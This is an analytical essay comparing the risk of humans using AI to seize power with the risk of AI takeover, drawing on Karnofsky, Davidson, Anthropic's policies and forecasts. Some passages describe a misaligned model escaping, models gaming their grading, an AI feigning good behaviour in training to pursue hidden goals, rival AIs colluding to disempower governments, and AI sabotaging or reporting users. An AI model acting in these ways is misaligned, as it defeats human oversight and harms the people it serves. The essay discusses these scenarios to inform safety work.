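Karnofsky's second kind of safeguard would have AI help oppose people who try to seize power. Like Shulman, he thinks it is valuable that anyone seizing power needs many helpers, any of whom might blow the whistle. He doubts that the world should give up this protection by building AI that cooperates with everyone, no questions asked.

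AI could refuse to help with a power grab, report it or sabotage it. Karnofsky thinks sabotage probably goes too far. He is also wary of reporting, because AI systems will sometimes accuse innocent people. Even a very accurate system could make mostly false accusations. Suppose an AI handles a billion requests a day and wrongly detects a coup plot in one out of ten million. It would accuse 100 innocent people a day, or 36,500 a year. If there were ten real plots that year and it caught all of them, only about one accusation in 3,650 would be true.

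Wiblin replies that even a small chance of being reported could deter plotters, and that a review process could throw out mistaken reports before they harmed anyone. A large company could review 100 cases a day. Deciding who should review them is harder, because a report would be of little use if it went to a company whose chief executive was the plotter, or to the police when the plotter was the president.

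Refusal is safer, because a mistaken refusal only deprives an innocent user of some help. Karnofsky's minimal version is just law-following AI, an idea he credits to the Institute for Law & AI. He admits that even this leaves questions such as which country's law applies.

If an AI refuses to help someone seize power, that person can rephrase the request or try to retrain the model. Karnofsky thinks AI should perhaps do more than refuse at that point, but he doesn't say what. The effectiveness of refusal therefore depends on the checks on training, at least when the person works for the company that trains the model.

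Karnofsky calls this early thinking. He says he has no plan that would bring the risk of power grabs below 1%, but he has many ideas that might reduce it somewhat, and he would be happy with that.

### His job and his stake in Anthropic

At the time of the interview, Karnofsky advised Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Much of this work concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. He was also working on a plan for dealing with human power grabs, which he hoped to pitch to the company and get into the policy. He told 80,000 Hours that he was describing only his own hopes.

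Wiblin put the value of the family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has since filed an S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Karnofsky called concern about his stake "totally legitimate". He said he doesn't care much about money, but doesn't expect anyone to take his word for it.

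This conflict of interest gives him no obvious reason to warn that the head of an AI company might take over the world, especially since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is his wife's brother. But his views that safety-minded companies should compete at the front of the AI race, and that they can greatly reduce the risks with little sacrifice, are much more convenient for him and deserve more suspicion. His earlier statements don't provide an independent check, because he was already married to Anthropic's president in 2023.

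Competing at the front also creates some of the danger he describes, because it is easier to seize power from within a company that is far ahead of its rivals. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is in effect racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and would eventually gamble on a decisive intervention in world affairs. Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would not be excited about a lead used to "crush everyone", and suggested that the world might instead aim to keep roughly its current balance of power through the transition.

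### What Anthropic has published since

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei counts AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. In a separate policy essay, he lists the balance of power between state and society as one of five areas that need rethinking because of AI.

Anthropic gives Claude an instruction close to Karnofsky's second safeguard in Claude's constitution, the public document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The resemblance doesn't show that Karnofsky wrote the instruction. Joe Carlsmith, a former colleague of Karnofsky's, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design the constitution.

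Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy took effect in February, seven months after the interview. Its table of dangerous capabilities has no separate entry for power grabs, but it does have one for AI that can automate research in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself, where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

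Once AI reaches that point, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. But the company says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that conflicts with the constitution. It also plans to have at least one disinterested outsider review its progress reports. Logs would make a secret loyalty harder to hide, but they would not stop a chief executive who could order staff to ignore an alert.

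Anthropic can also change the policy. A critic writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and that Karnofsky advocated the changes. He now prefers ambitious goals to specific commitments, which he thinks were a mistake. That preference may be sensible for safety research whose results nobody can predict, but it is less reassuring for rules meant to restrain the people in charge, because they are the most likely to want an exception.

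## How the risk competes with misalignment for attention

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. In a 2022 profile of AI risk, Hilton had counted about 300 people working on it and about $50 million in funding for 2020 alone. 80,000 Hours still ranked AI takeover as its top problem.

More recent figures are scarce and don't show a surge. A researcher at EuroSafeAI, one of the few groups in the field, has since estimated that perhaps a dozen people work on power concentration full-time, mostly at Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. 80,000 Hours may have also counted people who spend only part of their time on it, so the field hasn't necessarily shrunk.

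Funders have shown more interest. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has put out a call for proposals on the subject. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered seed funding, contracts and introductions to funders, even to people with no concrete idea of what to do. This suggests that the field is short of people and plans more than money.

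The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who commented on *New 80k problem profile* thought the risk was "equal or greater" than that of an AI takeover, and doubted whether the historical focus on misalignment had held up. The grantmaker hoped that by 2027 ten times as many people, or several hundred, would be doing useful work on it. The later count doesn't suggest that the field is close to that number. The comment was one employee's opinion, not a change in how Coefficient Giving spends its money.

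### Which is more likely

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates how likely the different routes are, and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Nonplus, a pseudonymous writer, posted the forecast on the forum LessWrong on 26 November, with a link to Forethought's newsletter.

Most of the 23% involves heads of government. The two likeliest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader allying with a top AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can notice when one of its companies grows too powerful and intervene.

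The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what those in control of it intend. It therefore shouldn't be compared directly with an unconditional estimate of the risk of AI takeover. Getting an overall forecast requires multiplying the 23% by the chance that both assumptions hold. If that chance is 50%, these scenarios contribute 11.5 percentage points, of which company leaders account for 4. The overall risk could be higher, because people might also seize power with AI that is less than superintelligent or only partly aligned.

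The condition also means that the two risks largely compete for the same probability. Suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive, that people solve alignment with probability *p*, and that half of the failures end in an AI takeover. The chance that a tiny group of people takes control is then 0.23*p*, and the chance of an AI takeover is 0.5(1 − *p*):

| Chance of solving alignment | A tiny group in control | AI takeover |
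|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.9% | 35% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 25% |
| 68% | 15.6% | 16% |
| 80% | 18.4% | 10% |

These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how two people could accept the same 23% and still rank the risks in opposite orders. They also show a downside to progress on alignment, since raising *p* by ten points lowers the chance of AI takeover by 5 points but raises the chance of human takeover by 2.3 points. That is still worthwhile unless a human takeover would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as an AI takeover.

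The 23% is a rough estimate. By the post's own account, the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The post gives a reason for the low figure for companies, but that reason may not hold through an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the top AI companies are now within a few months of one another, but warns that the leader could gain unprecedented power. She expects every country's military to eventually depend on AI for defence. A government in that position might recognise that its supplier had become too powerful but be unable to do much about it.

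### Which would be worse

Karnofsky guessed that a human takeover would be somewhat worse than an AI takeover. Davidson had leaned toward the same view in a January 2025 essay, now published by Forethought as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, and everyday life still rewards them, partly because nobody can read other people's thoughts. Developers choose what to reward in an AI, can watch it constantly, and train it extensively to be helpful, honest and harmless. Davidson finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

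But whoever takes over the world won't be a random person, so the comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would actually seize power. This could reverse the result, because the values of future AI are much more uncertain than those of people. Suppose values are scored so that higher is better, and the scores follow a bell curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and any person or AI system below −1 seizes power. AI systems have better values on average, but the ones that seize power average about −2.8, compared with about −1.5 for the people who do.

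Davidson draws such a graph but argues that it makes AI look too bad. In his view, whether people seize power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. For an AI, it depends more on whether it accepts correction, and developers might fail to make it do so yet still give it fairly good goals. The people who would seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and some would be vengeful or sadistic. He also thinks it very important that a superhuman AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could avoid them too by taking an AI's advice.

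Davidson acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on how developers train future systems. Most of that training may take place in automated environments that reward finishing a task, with little emphasis on kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might use the future for something of almost no value to people.

Readers raised this point when *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* appeared on LessWrong. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. If it is hard, he argued, an AI is more likely to seize power and would have worse values if it did. He expected training that rewards outcomes to become much more common and to make alignment harder. Another reader argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, in order to get the chance to pursue them, which would make the niceness of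 current models little reassurance.

Others replied that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone, because almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct, whereas many of the goals a misaligned AI might have would lead to extinction. One participant objected that past tyrants needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI. This is a good reason not to judge future rulers by past ones. But extinction would be permanent, while the survivors of even a terrible regime might one day replace it.

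Davidson's view is most plausible if alignment mostly works, which is also when a human takeover is most likely. People who think alignment is hard therefore have two reasons to reject the view.

### The case for keeping misalignment first

Some prominent researchers think alignment is going badly. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Davidson feared that similar training would undermine his argument.

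Even someone who worries most about misalignment can regard control of AI by a few people as a failure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that he expects AI takeover and human extinction by default. He puts the chance of a better future at roughly 25–30%. In that future, countries enforce agreements on AI development and decide democratically what values superintelligent systems should have. He wants the values chosen democratically because a handful of such systems would control everything, including the robot armies and the information people see.

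There is also an argument for solving alignment first. Shulman's safeguards against coups fail without it, but solving alignment would be worthwhile even if nobody had yet worked out how to prevent a coup.

Where the next person should work also depends on how many people already work on each risk. If an AI takeover were five times as likely as a human one but had ten times as many people trying to prevent it, power concentration would have twice as much risk per person working on it. This measure is crude because it assumes that a newcomer to either field would know what to do, which is doubtful in power concentration.

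### Work that helps with both

In both misalignment and AI-enabled power concentration, people build superhuman AI and the AI takes control, but the two threats differ in whose goals it serves. Much of what Forethought suggests to newcomers would help with both, including audits, information security, and openness about what AI systems can do and who is using how much computing power.

An audit that can find a hidden goal is useful whether somebody planted the goal or it emerged by accident in training. Good security makes it harder for a thief to steal a model and for a misaligned model to escape. One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* described a company that decides its models are too dangerous to use for AI research but fails to protect them. The first people to use the models for that research would then be whoever was able and willing to steal them, and those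 people would probably be worse than average.

One limit to the overlap is who should receive audit results. A chief executive has good reason to want to know if a model is accidentally misaligned. But if the model has a secret loyalty, the chief executive may have put it there, so the auditors need to report to someone else.

Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* also recommends buying AI from several suppliers. This is a good defence against a plotter inside one company, but it may do little against misalignment because, as Cotra points out, developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways. She imagines the AI systems of the American and Chinese militaries both being misaligned and, despite having different goals, cooperating to disempower both governments.

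### Where the two aims conflict

A single AI project is the clearest case. If a country merged its leading developers, they would no longer race one another and could spend more time on safety. But whoever ran the project would have no domestic competitor. In one scenario in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a company, country or coalition is the first to build artificial general intelligence, but competitors soon catch up and not much changes. A merger would remove the competitors best placed to catch up.

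Reducing the risk from one of the two largest routes in nonplus's forecast can increase the risk from the other. If a democracy merges its AI companies to stay ahead of an autocracy, its own head of government can more easily join forces with the only developer that matters. But if it keeps the companies separate and lets each take its time, the autocracy may get a chance to overtake it.

Government oversight raises a similar problem. Officials who inspect AI companies can stop a reckless or power-hungry chief executive, but the head of government they answer to may gain influence over the same systems. If heads of government account for most of the risk of power concentration, oversight could add more risk than it removes. But the risk from companies looks small partly because governments can step in, so weakening governments would increase that risk.

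It helps if the executive isn't the only branch that gains. Hadshar told Qureshi that she wants several branches of government to have the best AI. Yonathan Arbel, writing in *AI Frontiers*, opposes nationalising AI and prefers narrower powers, such as taxation and a right to pause development. Even a right to pause could be dangerous if one person controlled it, because they might use it only against companies that refused to cooperate.

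In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. People who fear heads of state can see this as a company checking the government and being punished for it. The dispute also fits the claim that a company can't easily get past its own government. Those who fear companies more can reply that an unelected chief executive shouldn't decide what a democracy's army may do.

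A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* argued that safety requires some concentration of power. If cheap AI could design weapons that threaten everyone, governments would have to keep the most powerful systems out of most people's hands, which would require enough surveillance and force to do so. The commenter thought the useful question was how to widen political control over a small number of systems, perhaps by having a legislature vote on the systems' priorities. Hadshar agreed that some concentration is probably necessary, but was unsure how much.

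### A ban, generous rulers and ties to the industry

The competition between the two risks matters little to those who want to ban superintelligence, because a ban that held would prevent a misaligned superintelligence from taking over and a few people from owning an obedient one. Hadshar argued that a ban might have to cover less capable AI too. A commenter on LessWrong replied that it would have to anyway, because AI that matched human researchers could soon build something better. Another commenter suggested allowing capable AI but limiting it to uses such as teaching, so that people keep their jobs and their bargaining power.

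The rejoinder is a good argument about superintelligence, but it doesn't address a president whose robot soldiers are merely competent and loyal. A ban would also need enforcing. As training became cheaper, governments would have to look for illegal projects in more places, and this surveillance could itself help an aspiring dictator. So the case for a ban is stronger as a protection against AI takeover than against human takeover.

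The commenter who expected rulers to run out of luxuries and turn to altruism has another reason to fear concentrated power less, which is that altruists could bargain with rulers who don't care either way and so prevent the worst suffering with little sacrifice. A reader objected that most people today do almost nothing for poor strangers, and that those who do help are unlikely to win or keep power. Bargaining would also be difficult because people who have lost all their power have very little to offer.

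In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the effective altruism movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants humanists to lead instead.

Effective altruists who work on this risk do have close ties to AI companies. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both went to work for Anthropic. Forethought says that it advises staff at frontier AI companies and that its research led to the creation of a venture capital firm, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Advising insiders may be the quickest way to get companies to adopt checks on their chief executives, but advisers who depend on access have a reason not to offend the people who grant it. A sceptic might also point out that a forecast in Forethought's newsletter ranks heads of government as more dangerous than company leaders. But Forethought warned plainly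 about company heads in its report on coups, and the forecast includes a reason for its ranking that anyone can examine.

The complaint about handing the future to AI fits less well. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he considers both disasters and recommends neither. Williams has a stronger point about what the movement might be unwilling to propose. Audits and tighter security let AI companies carry on with their business, while a ban on superintelligence would cost their employees and shareholders a great deal, including some of the movement's best-known members.
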